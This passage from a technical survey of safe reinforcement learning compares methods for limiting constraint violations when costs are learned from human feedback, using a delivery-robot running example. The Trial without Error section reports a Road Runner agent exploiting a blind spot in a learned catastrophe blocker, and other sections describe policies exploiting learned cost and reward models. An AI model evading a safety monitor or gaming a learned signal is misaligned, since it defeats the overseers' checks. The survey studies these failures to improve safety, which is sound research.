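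In the fourth case, the version space is empty. Taken literally, the definition then certifies every policy, because no rule is left to exclude any of them. The algorithm should instead stop and report the contradiction.

If the rater makes one mistake per 100 labels, there is a 94 per cent chance of at least one mistake in 280 labels, although many mistakes would only make the robot too cautious. Taking the majority vote of three independent raters would reduce this chance to about 8 per cent but require three times as many labels. The vote would not help if all three raters watched a recording in which a parked van hid the pedestrian.

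The effect is similar when the class of candidate rules doesn't include the true one. Suppose every candidate rule is a single speed limit, but the safe speed is lower on wet pavement. If the labels all come from dry days, every rule still consistent with them allows 1.5 metres per second, so the robot also passes at that speed in the rain. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on a correct class a major limitation.

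Adding wetness to the candidate rules would fix this problem, but more rules would then fit the same labels, so the robot would have to stay cautious for longer and request more labels. A class containing every possible rule would always include the correct one, but the robot could then learn nothing from a label about any other case.

### States with no safe way out

The assumption that a safe policy is known is also a strong one. Stopping, for example, is not safe on a level crossing. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, one metre from a brick wall. The driver has no safe action left, even if each earlier action looked safe at the time. The paper's algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore requires all actions until the end of the episode to be safe with high probability.

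LoBiSaRL uses a generalised linear model, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)=\mu\big(w^\top\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad \mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The designer supplies the features $\phi$, and the agent estimates the weights $w$ from a noisy yes-or-no observation after every step. The agent uses a lower confidence limit $\ell(s,a)$ for the weighted sum as a cautious safety score. When there is little data, it can instead use a limit based on how safe the starting state is and how much the score could have changed since.

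To look ahead, the algorithm needs a conservative policy that changes the state only slightly at each step, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. It also assumes that the features change gradually with the state and action. At step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, the agent may take an action only if

$$\ell(s_t,a_t)-L_1\big[L_2\,(T-t)+(L_3-1)\,x_t\big]\ \ge\ z$$

Here $z$ is the lowest acceptable score, $x_t$ limits how far the action may differ from the conservative one, and $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are constants that follow from the smoothness assumptions. The first deduction covers changes that would happen even under the conservative policy, and the second covers the effect of the current action. If the score is still high enough after both, the robot can reach the end of the episode safely by driving conservatively from the next step on.

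Suppose the robot has 50 steps left and $z$ is 7, which gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe and all 50 together about 96 per cent. The score could fall by 0.02 per step under the conservative policy, or 1 over the 50 steps. It could fall by another 0.5 for each metre per second the robot now drives above the conservative speed. If the present score is 9 at every speed and $x$ is the extra speed, the condition is $9-1-0.5x\ge 7$, so the robot may drive at most 2 metres per second faster than the conservative policy.

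Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 squares. The agent moved in its intended direction only 80 per cent of the time. The table shows average results, with reward given relative to that of an agent that ignored safety.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
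| Checks only the next action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining violations but reduced the reward by about a tenth. The linear model did badly even though its agent tried to be safe, which shows how much the results depend on the form of the model. The grids were built to follow the generalised linear model, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the true safety rule had a different form. Even for grids of this kind, 100 results without a violation cannot rule out violations in up to 3 per cent of grids.

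LoBiSaRL tolerates noisy feedback and does not need a safe action in every state. But it needs a safety observation after every step, and the designer has to know the smoothness constants. If the designer sets them too low, the agent may still seem able to reach the end safely when it can't.

### Growing a safe set from numeric costs

An older group of methods uses smoothness to predict the safety of new behaviour from numeric measurements. They usually use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from its values at a few points. Its estimates become less certain further from those points. The agent acts only where even a pessimistic estimate satisfies the limit, and each new measurement lets it explore a little further.

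In a simplified example, the limit on cost is 1, and the designer knows that cost rises by at most 0.4 for each extra metre per second. The robot measures a cost of 0.6 at 1 metre per second, so it may try 2 metres per second, where the cost can be at most 1. If it measures 0.8 there, it may go up to 2.5. If it then measures 0.95, it may go up to about 2.6. The steps become shorter as the measured cost approaches the limit.

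Yes-or-no labels give no such margin, so a "safe" label at 1 metre per second can't justify trying 1.1. Bennett and colleagues point out that these earlier methods also assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result.

### Known costs, unknown dynamics

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies the same pessimism to the dynamics, meaning how the state changes in response to an action, and assumes the cost function is known. The delivery robot might be given the cost of touching a pedestrian, which is 1, but not how far it slides when it brakes on wet leaves.

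ActSafe keeps a set of dynamics models that fit the data so far and judges each policy by the highest expected total cost that any of them predicts. Suppose the limit is 1 and three models predict costs of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2 for a new route. ActSafe rejects the route because the third prediction exceeds the limit, even though the average is below 0.8. If the robot then brakes on wet leaves along routes already known to be safe, and the results rule out the third model, ActSafe accepts the new route.

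The algorithm first ignores the reward and follows the safe policies whose predicted outcomes are most uncertain. This narrows the set of models, which allows the algorithm to classify more policies as safe. It then maximises the reward over those policies. An agent that pursued reward from the beginning might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy was safe.

The theory requires smooth dynamics and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected total cost then stays within the threshold in every episode. After enough episodes, the algorithm also finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach by gradually expanding the safe set. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

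In two simple simulated control tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average model did incur safety costs, but it earned more reward afterwards. For navigation tasks in which the agent saw only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. In these tasks, ActSafe broke the constraint much less often than three other methods but earned slightly less reward than the best of them.

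These image-based runs began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations did not count. That is 4 per cent of the training steps, or 200 full episodes of 1,000 steps each. As and colleagues suggest collecting this data under supervision or in a controlled setting. The delivery company would need to complete 200 rides of that length before any claim of safe exploration applied.

### A constraint for every sampled model

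Finding the worst plausible model exactly is too hard in practice, so ActSafe relies on approximations that its theorem does not cover. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw $M$ dynamics models at random and require the policy to meet the constraint in all of them:

$$J_C(\pi,f_m)\le d-\Delta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M$$

The proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the true dynamics, and the margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. As new data arrives, the algorithm adjusts the sampled models to keep them within the range the data supports.

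The difficulty is drawing enough models. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being close enough, drawing about 300 gives 95 per cent confidence that at least one is close enough. But a model must be close for every variable that describes the state. If the chance is 1 per cent for each of four variables, only one model in 100 million is close for all of them, and the company would need about 300 million models for the same confidence.

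The simulations by Vignola and colleagues support the method but don't confirm the guarantee. They used 30 models, which would give 95 per cent confidence only if each had about a 10 per cent chance of being close, and drew them with a faster procedure that the theorem does not cover. In the main tests on the same two control tasks, the algorithm still met the constraint throughout and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that enforced the constraint only on the average model broke it in both tasks.

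Unlike ActSafe, the algorithm also maximises reward from the beginning, but it requires each policy to visit situations with at least a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the requirement changes nothing. In the pendulum task, the algorithm reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, one that explored for the first three episodes and one that explored for the first five.

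Vignola and colleagues also trained a fast remote-controlled car to drive round a stack of tyres, starting with recorded drives. The car's reward improved and its collision cost stayed within the limit in all three runs. This version used neural networks, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Both ActSafe and this algorithm can miss good policies that are not connected to the safe ones they start with. Suppose the robot can cross a cycle path safely either slowly, after a cyclist has passed, or quickly, before the cyclist arrives, but would hit the cyclist at a medium speed. An agent that starts slowly and expands its safe set in small steps will never reach the higher speed. SABRE could query the rater about the fast crossing directly if its candidate rules allow for two separate safe ranges.

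### What each guarantee requires

| Method | Safety signal | Guarantee during training | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | Yes-or-no labels on request, between episodes | No unsafe actions, with certainty | A safe policy for every state; the true rule is in the class; no wrong labels |
| LoBiSaRL | Noisy yes-or-no observation after every step | No unsafe actions, with high probability | The safety model has the right form; features change smoothly; a conservative policy exists |
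| Earlier Gaussian-process methods | Numeric measurement at every step | No unsafe actions, with high probability | Smooth safety function; predictable movement; a safe starting point |
| ActSafe | Known cost function | Expected total cost within the threshold, with high probability | Smooth dynamics; a safe initial policy |
| Sampling-based method | Known cost function | Expected total cost within the threshold, with high probability | Smooth dynamics; an initial policy that is safe in every plausible model; enough sampled models |

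The last two methods limit only the expected cost, so even with a limit of 1, one ride in 20 could have a cost of 20. A designer who cannot accept any collision could set the limit to zero, but the proofs require an initial policy that already meets the limit. For the sampling-based method, that policy's expected cost must be below the limit by some margin.

Only SABRE treats labels as scarce. The two methods with known costs also compute the cost of simulated trajectories, and no rater could label thousands of those. To use these methods with a learned cost, the designer would have to make them pessimistic about the cost as well as the model. If the robot had three plausible models of its braking and four plausible speed limits, a policy would have to be safe in all 12 combinations. Ruling out any of the speed limits would take more labels, since more data about braking would only rule out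 some of the models.

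## How many violations occur while the constraint is still being learned?

The guarantees in the previous section need a known safe policy or something close to one, and most also need a cost that is known or visible at every step. An agent without these will sometimes break the constraint while it learns. It can still be possible to prove a limit on its total violations, and with several practical methods the violations occur while a human is driving, in a learned simulator or in previously recorded data.

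### Adding up the excess

Let $\pi_k$ be the agent's policy in episode $k$. The cumulative violation over $K$ episodes is

$$V_+(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

Only policies with an expected cost above the threshold $d$ add to this sum. Some papers leave out the maximum and add up $J_C(\pi_k)-d$, so an expected cost below the threshold in one episode offsets one above it in another. Suppose the delivery robot's threshold is 1, and it completes 100 rides with an expected cost of 0.5 and then 50 rides with an expected cost of 2. The cumulative violation is 50, but the signed sum is $-50+50=0$, even though the robot's earlier caution does not protect pedestrians on the last 50 rides.

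### Optimism about unknown costs

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyse agents that begin with no knowledge of the rewards, the costs or the dynamics. They assume only that some policy meets the constraint. Their main algorithm, OptCMDP, repeats four steps:

1. It averages the costs it has observed for each action in each state.
2. It subtracts a margin of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of observations.
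3. It finds the best policy that meets the threshold under these lowered costs and some plausible model of the dynamics.
4. It runs that policy for one episode and updates the averages.

Lowering the costs keeps the truly best policy among the candidates, so the agent never rules it out by mistake. But some candidates break the real constraint, and the agent will try them. Each attempt adds observations and shrinks the margin. If the excess in episode $k$ is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, the total is

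$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\approx 2\sqrt{K}$$

or about 200 over 10,000 episodes. Four times as many episodes only double the total, so the average excess per episode tends to zero. The full bound also grows with the number of states and with the square of the episode length.

This is a poor guarantee for rare harm. Suppose the threshold is 0 and crossing the market causes a collision 1 per cent of the time. Ignoring constants, the margin stays above 0.01 until the robot has made 10,000 crossings. Until then the algorithm treats the crossing as safe, and the robot has about 100 collisions. If the collision rate is 0.1 per cent, the robot needs a million crossings and has about 1,000 collisions. The rarer harm causes more collisions in total because the margin for costs depends only on the number of observations. Efroni and colleagues use a margin for the dynamics that also shrinks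 when an event is rare. A similar margin for costs would reduce both totals to a few collisions.

OptCMDP also has to solve a large optimisation problem before every episode. Efroni and colleagues therefore analyse two algorithms based on the Lagrangian method that need less computation, but they could bound only the signed sum for these. They suspect that the limitation comes from the algorithms rather than from their proof, but they leave the question open. It matters in practice because most of the learned-cost methods in earlier sections train their policies with a Lagrange multiplier. When the multiplier oscillates, the agent alternates between violating the constraint and being more cautious than it requires, and the cautious episodes offset the violations in the signed sum.

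The bound on the signed sum holds at every point in training, so earlier caution can offset a long run of violations, but later caution can't.

### A tighter threshold at the start

The total stops growing with $K$ if the agent aims below the threshold by more than its likely error. Suppose the threshold is 1, the robot's error in ride $k$ is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the robot aims for a cost of $1-2/\sqrt{k}$. Its true cost is then at most $1-1/\sqrt{k}$, which is below the threshold.

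In the early rides, the target may be lower than any policy can reach. If the safest policy has a cost of 0.5, the robot can't reach its target before ride 16, so at most 15 rides can exceed the threshold, however long training lasts. If the safest policy has a cost of 0.75, the maximum rises to 63. A robot that already knows a safe policy can follow it during these rides and avoid even those violations, as long as it still learns something about other routes.

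Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, use a shrinking margin of this kind. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics, draws one model from it before each episode and plans as if that model were correct. They prove that the expected total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on $K$, while the lost reward still grows as $\sqrt{K}$. The agent needs no safe policy in advance, but it must be given a cost below the threshold that some policy can achieve. They contrast this with DOPE, a 2022 algorithm that avoids all violations with high probability but needs a known safe policy to start from.

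The constant bound has three limitations. It covers the signed sum, so slack can cancel violations. It is an average over the environments the designer considered possible, so the total in any one of them may be higher. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the cost of every action, although Kalagarla and colleagues say that averages of observed costs could be used instead.

The margin in the proof is also very large, about $3{,}200/\sqrt{k}$ for a problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode. With a threshold of 2, the agent's cost target stays below zero for about 2.5 million episodes. No policy can meet that target, so the multiplier keeps rising. If the known achievable cost is 1, the penalty for one unit of cost passes 600 by episode 10,000, while the most reward a whole episode can give is 10. The agent therefore avoids cost almost regardless of reward. A designer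 would have to shrink the margin to get useful behaviour, and the proof would then no longer apply.

### One label for every ten rides

All of these results assume that the agent sees its costs or already knows them. To illustrate what changes when it doesn't, suppose the excess on each ride is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of labelled rides, and the rater labels every step of one ride in ten.

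| Labels and driving | Total excess over 10,000 rides |
|---|---|
| Every ride labelled | About 200 |
| One ride in ten labelled, the newest policy on every ride | About 620 |
| One ride in ten labelled, a known safe policy on all other rides | About 62 |

If only one ride in ten is labelled, the total excess over a fixed number of rides roughly triples, because the error after a given number of rides is $\sqrt{10}$ times as large. The total rises roughly tenfold if the company instead wants to reach a given level of safety. The robot needs 400 labelled rides to bring the excess down to 0.05. With a label for every ride, the total excess by then is about 39. With one label in ten, the robot needs 4,000 rides and the total is about 385, because it repeats each mistake ten times before the next correction.

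In the last row of the table, the robot tries new behaviour only when someone will label the ride, and otherwise follows a policy known to be safe. This cuts the total to about 62, but on nine rides in ten the robot then earns only what the safe policy earns.

The illustration makes the robot's task easier by assuming a label for every step. None of these proofs covers the case where the robot gets only one label per ride.

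### A person who blocks the dangerous action

A supervisor can also prevent violations directly. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn three Atari games, checking each action before it took effect and replacing catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty for each replacement. After about four and a half hours, an image classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set the classifier to block too much rather than too little.

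The experimenters defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. The learned blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each.

In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level was the catastrophe, the blocker failed. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, which earns the agent more points than going on to the second. An early version of the blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait for the pursuing coyote in the top right corner, which the blocker did not classify as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

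The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. This reduced deaths from 2,000 to 100 per million frames, compared with 5,000 without oversight.

The blocker also had to stay on after the agent mastered its game. In Pong, a trained agent still attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the agent's learning and made it always choose its most probable action. Saunders and colleagues conclude that continued training made the agent forget the penalty. In comparison runs, an agent that received large penalties but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes.

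They estimate the human time as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. For Pong this gives $0.8\times166\times120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The ratio $\rho$ was so low because the untrained agent kept attempting the forbidden move. If the agent had already learned to avoid it, $\rho$ would have been around 100,000 and the labelling would have taken 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they estimate at least a year.

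The delivery robot would take even longer to supervise. If it attempts one dangerous step in 1,000 rides of 1,000 steps, $\rho$ is a million. At the speed used for Pong, and with the same number of examples, a supervisor would have to watch for about three years. Supervising a careful agent is safer but takes much longer, because the agent provides so few examples of danger.

The method also assumes that a person can avert the harm at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that could be averted this way. If a robot has entered a narrow crossing too fast, the person may have no safe action left to substitute.

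### Less human control on a real robot

Newer systems shorten training and automate most of the help. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A learned scheduler gives control to the policy being trained, to a controller that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or to a scripted plan for the task. A person can override any of these. The table gives averages over the five tasks for this system and three earlier ones.

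| System | Source of help | Task success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A human operator | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | Automatic recovery based on one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | A recovery policy learned in advance | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | A scheduler that learns during training | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Training took between 18,000 and 82,000 steps per task, or about half an hour to a little over two hours. That is short enough for one person to watch all of it, which was impossible with the Atari agents.

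The fall in human control doesn't show that violations fell, though. Lin and colleagues count the steps a person controlled, but not how often the arm did something unsafe. They report that people took over mainly in early training, when the policy might enter unsafe states. The scheduler's objective includes the task reward and penalties for using help, but no safety cost. The scheduler also regularly makes the policy run without automatic help to test its competence, which is useful for learning but could expose the arm to more danger.

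The agent still needed help. Automatic controllers and people together controlled 56 per cent of steps. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed the scripted plan. Somebody had to write that plan, so part of the saving came from moving human work from supervision to programming.

### Judging imagined rides

An agent can learn about a danger without encountering it if people evaluate simulated trajectories. ReQueST, a method from 2020, learns a simulator from people's safe demonstrations, then asks people to rate trajectories generated in it. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the method with human contractors in a simulated 3D arena where the agent had to collect three apples. In one version the agent could fall off the edge of the arena, and in another it had to avoid touching two blocks that controlled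 its reward signal.

- Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours and tried to stay safe. Their 15,000 trajectories trained a model that predicts the next images from past images and actions.
- A contractor rated 500 short imagined clips by drawing a curve with the mouse. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near a danger.
- The algorithm then searched for imagined trajectories that the reward model rated very high or very low, which tend to expose its mistakes. A contractor rated 200 of these. The two rounds of rating took ten hours.
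- In the real arena, the agent repeatedly imagined 128 action sequences, chose the one with the highest predicted reward and carried out its first half.

In the version with an edge, ReQueST's training led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent. Even in the easiest arena, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. Every fall in ReQueST's training was a mistake by a contractor who was exploring, because the agent itself entered the real arena only after training.

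The contractors' mistakes turned out to be unnecessary. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every unsafe trajectory and repeated the whole process, including the ratings, the final agent was not significantly less safe. Near misses gave the raters enough to judge. But some dangers have no near misses. The researchers give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the robot lets go.

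ReQueST did worse at the task itself, with its agent eating two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three. ReQueST's final policy still made unsafe moves, particularly in the arenas with blocks. The standard agent had the true reward but only a small penalty for falling, because larger penalties stopped it learning. A Lagrangian agent with a learned cost would have been a closer comparison, and the researchers say this would be valuable to test.

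For the delivery robot, ReQueST would replace dangerous practice with many hours of careful human driving and a simulator good enough for a rater to recognise danger in it. Planning would also have to become much faster, because the agent took about 15 minutes on 50 machines to plan an episode that lasts 15 seconds at normal speed.

### Violations in old recordings

Offline learning, as in RCI, trains only on existing recordings, so it causes no new violations until somebody runs the policy. Whether it reduces harm depends on where the recordings came from. If a company already has years of recorded rides by human operators, the incidents in them happened regardless of the training, but if it sends out a robot with an unsafe policy to collect examples, the violations simply occur earlier, during data collection.

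Rahtz and colleagues point out two further limits. People can label only the behaviour in the recordings, and without a simulator the only way to check the finished policy is to run it in the real world. For a standard of one collision in 1,000 rides, the check described earlier requires about 3,000 rides without a collision. If the policy is ten times worse than the standard, the first collision will come after about 100 rides on average. The problem would then be found through the kind of accident that offline learning was meant to avoid.

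### Final policies and whole training runs

Papers on learned costs mostly report how safe the policy is at the end of training. TraCeS's mean costs, for example, come from separate evaluation episodes. Chirra and colleagues give a single violation rate or cost for each method in 11 of their tasks. For the three highway scenarios, they plot RLSF's violation rate during training. The rate became comparable to that of a Lagrangian agent with the true cost and was far below that of an agent that ignored cost. But they don't give the total number of violations, even though the untrained policy was very unsafe in these tasks.

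The rate of unsafe steps at the end of training can greatly understate how many occurred over the whole run. Suppose each drive has 100 steps, and the share of unsafe steps falls steadily from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent over the first 1,000 drives, then stays there for another 9,000. Applying the final rate to the whole run gives an estimate of 5,000 unsafe steps, but the actual total is nearly 30,000, with 85 per cent of them in the first tenth of training.

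These early violations are also part of how RLSF learns. By the time the evaluator corrects an underestimated danger, the agent has already committed at least one violation, and usually more, because the labels arrive only after a round of driving. Choosing trajectories better can reduce the number of labels without reducing the number of violations, because the agent has already driven every trajectory it might send to the evaluator.

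The total excess above the threshold isn't enough on its own either. In one of the Goal tasks, the threshold is a cost of 40 per 1,000-step episode, and RLSF's final policy has a mean cost of 35. If an agent incurred a cost of 35 in every episode for 20 million training steps, it would never exceed the threshold but would accumulate a cost of 700,000. Readers need the excess to see whether the agent obeyed the constraint, and the total cost to see how much harm the constraint allowed.

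The average cost over all training steps, which Ray and colleagues recommended reporting in 2019, would supply most of the missing information. It should also cover the data collected before training. Rahtz and colleagues include the contractors' falls in ReQueST's violation count. By the same rule, TraCeS's count should include any violations in the labelled data its cost model learned from before the policy began to drive, unless those recordings already existed for another purpose.

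## What happens when the learned cost model is wrong?

A learned cost model can raise false alarms, predicting a cost for harmless steps, which makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be. It can also miss dangers, predicting no cost for unsafe steps, and the policy can then break the true constraint while its predicted cost stays within the threshold.

### Why a few missed dangers do so much harm

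Suppose the delivery robot can choose among 1,000 routes. Of these, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe shortcuts, all of them faster than any safe route. The cost model classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly, so it labels 45 safe routes unsafe and five shortcuts safe. The 45 false alarms hardly matter, because 855 safe routes remain. But the robot takes the fastest route labelled safe, which is one of the five shortcuts, so it breaks the constraint on every ride even though the model is right about 95 per cent of routes.

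*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem in language models trained on a learned reward. The policy can move into unfamiliar regions where the reward model gives high scores to responses that are no better. With a learned cost, the policy moves into regions where the predicted cost is too low. If the multiplier also depends on predicted cost, it falls because the constraint appears to be met.

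Continued labelling tends to correct missed dangers but not false alarms, because the robot avoids the routes that the cost model wrongly rates as unsafe. Once labelling stops, any remaining missed dangers also go uncorrected.

### Why RLSF errs towards caution

RLSF, which copies each segment's verdict onto all its steps, makes mostly false alarms. Suppose waiting at a bus stop is harmless but appears in 30 accepted segments and 50 rejected ones, because the robot often crowds somebody soon afterwards. Its estimated probability of being safe is

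$$p^*=\frac{30}{30+50}=0.375$$

This is below one half, so RLSF gives waiting a cost of 1. With correct labels, a truly unsafe step always has a $p^*$ of 0 and a cost of 1, so all the errors point the same way. For any policy $\pi$, Chirra and colleagues prove that

$$J_{\hat C}(\pi)-J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{(s_t,a_t)\text{ is safe and } n_{\text{unsafe}}>n_{\text{safe}}\}\Big]\ge 0$$

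where $J_{\hat C}$ is the expected total of the learned costs and the two counts are the step's appearances in rejected and accepted segments. If a ride contains one crowding step and four waits at bus stops, its learned cost is 5 and its true cost is 1. A policy that keeps the learned cost within the threshold must also keep the true cost within it.

Chirra and colleagues expect the bias to shrink with more data or shorter segments, but only single-step labels are guaranteed to remove it. More data helps only if it changes the mix of rides. With 300 accepted and 500 rejected segments, for example, $p^*$ is still 0.375.

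The proof assumes that every label is correct, but in practice the majority rule tolerates random mistakes. If the evaluator gives the wrong verdict on a share $\varepsilon$ of segments, $p^*$ moves to $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p^*$, which stays on the same side of one half as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With 20 per cent errors and plenty of labels, an unsafe step has a $p^*$ of 0.2 and keeps its cost of 1. The protection is weaker with few labels. If the step appears in only three segments, at the same error rate, there is a 10 per cent chance that at least two have the wrong label.

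Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose the robot sometimes clips a pedestrian's bag, and raters overlook this in 60 per cent of the segments where it is the only violation. Then $p^*$ is 0.6 and the learned cost is 0, however many labels the company buys.

The proof also assumes that every state appears in the feedback. For a state that nobody has labelled, both counts are zero and $p^*$ is undefined. The neural network still produces a prediction by extrapolating from other states, but nothing guarantees that this prediction is conservative.

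### What a looser threshold gains and risks

Since RLSF's learned costs are too high, Chirra and colleagues tried raising the threshold from $d$ to $d+\delta$. They tested this on the car that drives in circles, where the bias was relatively large. Raising the threshold improved performance, and larger values of $\delta$ improved it more. But the policy is guaranteed to be safe only if $\delta$ is no larger than the bias, which the designer doesn't know.

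The bias also depends on the policy, so a value of $\delta$ that is right at one point in training can be wrong later. Suppose the true limit is 1 and the current policy crowds pedestrians on one step per ride and sets off three false alarms. Its learned cost is 4, so the designer sets $\delta=3$. A second policy avoids the bus stops and crowds pedestrians on four steps per ride. Its learned cost is also 4, so it passes despite causing four times the permitted harm. If crowding saves more time than avoiding the bus stops loses, the robot will switch to the second policy. The company could estimate the bias by paying for step-by-step labels on a few rides, but it would have to do so again as the policy changed.

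### Errors that appear when the policy changes

A cost model is trained on trajectories from earlier policies. Suppose the robot drove at 1 metre per second in those trajectories, and raters labelled passes closer than 1 metre as unsafe. The model may learn that only distance matters. When the policy later speeds up to 3 metres per second, a gap of 1.5 metres is too small, but the model still predicts no cost. This is called distribution shift, because the policy's behaviour now differs from the model's training data. RLSF collects labels on novel trajectories partly for this reason.

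Labelling new rides between rounds of training updates the model's data to match the current policy. The theory behind TraCeS depends on this match because Low and colleagues replace the true constraint with one on predicted scores, which is a good approximation only if the scores are accurate for rides from the current policy. Experiments also support labelling new rides. PbCRL, which learns costs from comparisons and safety labels, exceeded the cost limit on the Goal task when its model received no new labels during policy training.

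However, the labels always describe the previous policy. The more the policy changes between rounds, the longer it can exploit an error before anyone sees it. One remedy is to limit the change, which RLHF usually does with a penalty that grows as the language model's responses become less like those of a reference model. In RCI, where new labels are impossible, Gelo and colleagues use a policy learner that stays close to the recorded actions. They warn that the policy may still become overcautious if too many of the recorded trajectories are unsafe, and may not learn safe alternatives if too few are safe.

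### Cost critics that underestimate even known costs

A second source of missed danger lies in the cost critic. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, show that critics tend to underestimate future cost even when the agent sees the true cost of every step. When the constraint is broken, the policy moves towards the actions with the lowest estimated cost, and these are often the actions whose estimates happen to be too low. If $\epsilon_{a}$ is random error with a mean of zero, then

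$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a}\big(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_{a}\big)\Big]\le\min_{a}Q_C(s,a)$$

Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The lower of the two estimates is 0.8 three times in four, so it averages 0.9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 0.8. The critic uses these low values to estimate the cost of earlier steps, so those estimates tend to be too low as well.

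Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates from the critics in two standard algorithms with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. Dangerous states therefore looked safe, and the agent sought them out when they offered high rewards.

Their remedy, MICE, stores recent unsafe states in a memory. Each new state $s$ receives an extra cost $c_I(s)$, which is higher the more closely it resembles states in the memory. The critic's target becomes

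$$c(s,a)+\beta\,c_I(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s',a')]$$

MICE raises the weight $\beta$ when the critic's estimates are lower than the costs observed on recent trajectories, and lowers it when they are higher. Gao and colleagues report significantly fewer violations with similar reward. But MICE uses the true cost of each step to decide what to store in its memory. With a learned cost, a danger the model missed would never be stored, and a false alarm would be stored and penalized a second time.

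Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also attribute violations to biased cost estimates and to exploration that ignores cost. Their method's critics learn a distribution of future costs rather than one average, and estimate cost conservatively. The paper reports competitive safety at test time and controlled costs during data collection in speed-limit, navigation and driving tasks.

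### Pessimism when several models disagree

Using an ensemble of cost models is another way to be cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* lists three rules from earlier work for combining several reward models: take the average, take the worst value, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. For costs, the worst value is the highest, and the multiple of the variance is added to the average. Suppose four cost models predict the cost of entering each of two streets, and the robot may enter a street only if its combined estimate is at most 0.5.

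| Rule | Street A (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | Street B (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average plus twice the variance | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Highest prediction | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The average allows both streets, while the other two rules exclude B. Excluding B loses the robot a useful street if the first three models are right, but avoids a danger the other three missed if the fourth is right. The variance rule lets the designer choose how much reward to give up for this protection, but the right multiple is hard to know in advance.

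*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four cost critics' estimates to decide whether to allow an action, so one critic's low estimate isn't enough to let it through. The paper presents this as a heuristic. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead lowers predicted rewards and raises predicted costs where its model of the environment is uncertain. In tests that included real hardware, the agent met its constraint throughout learning.

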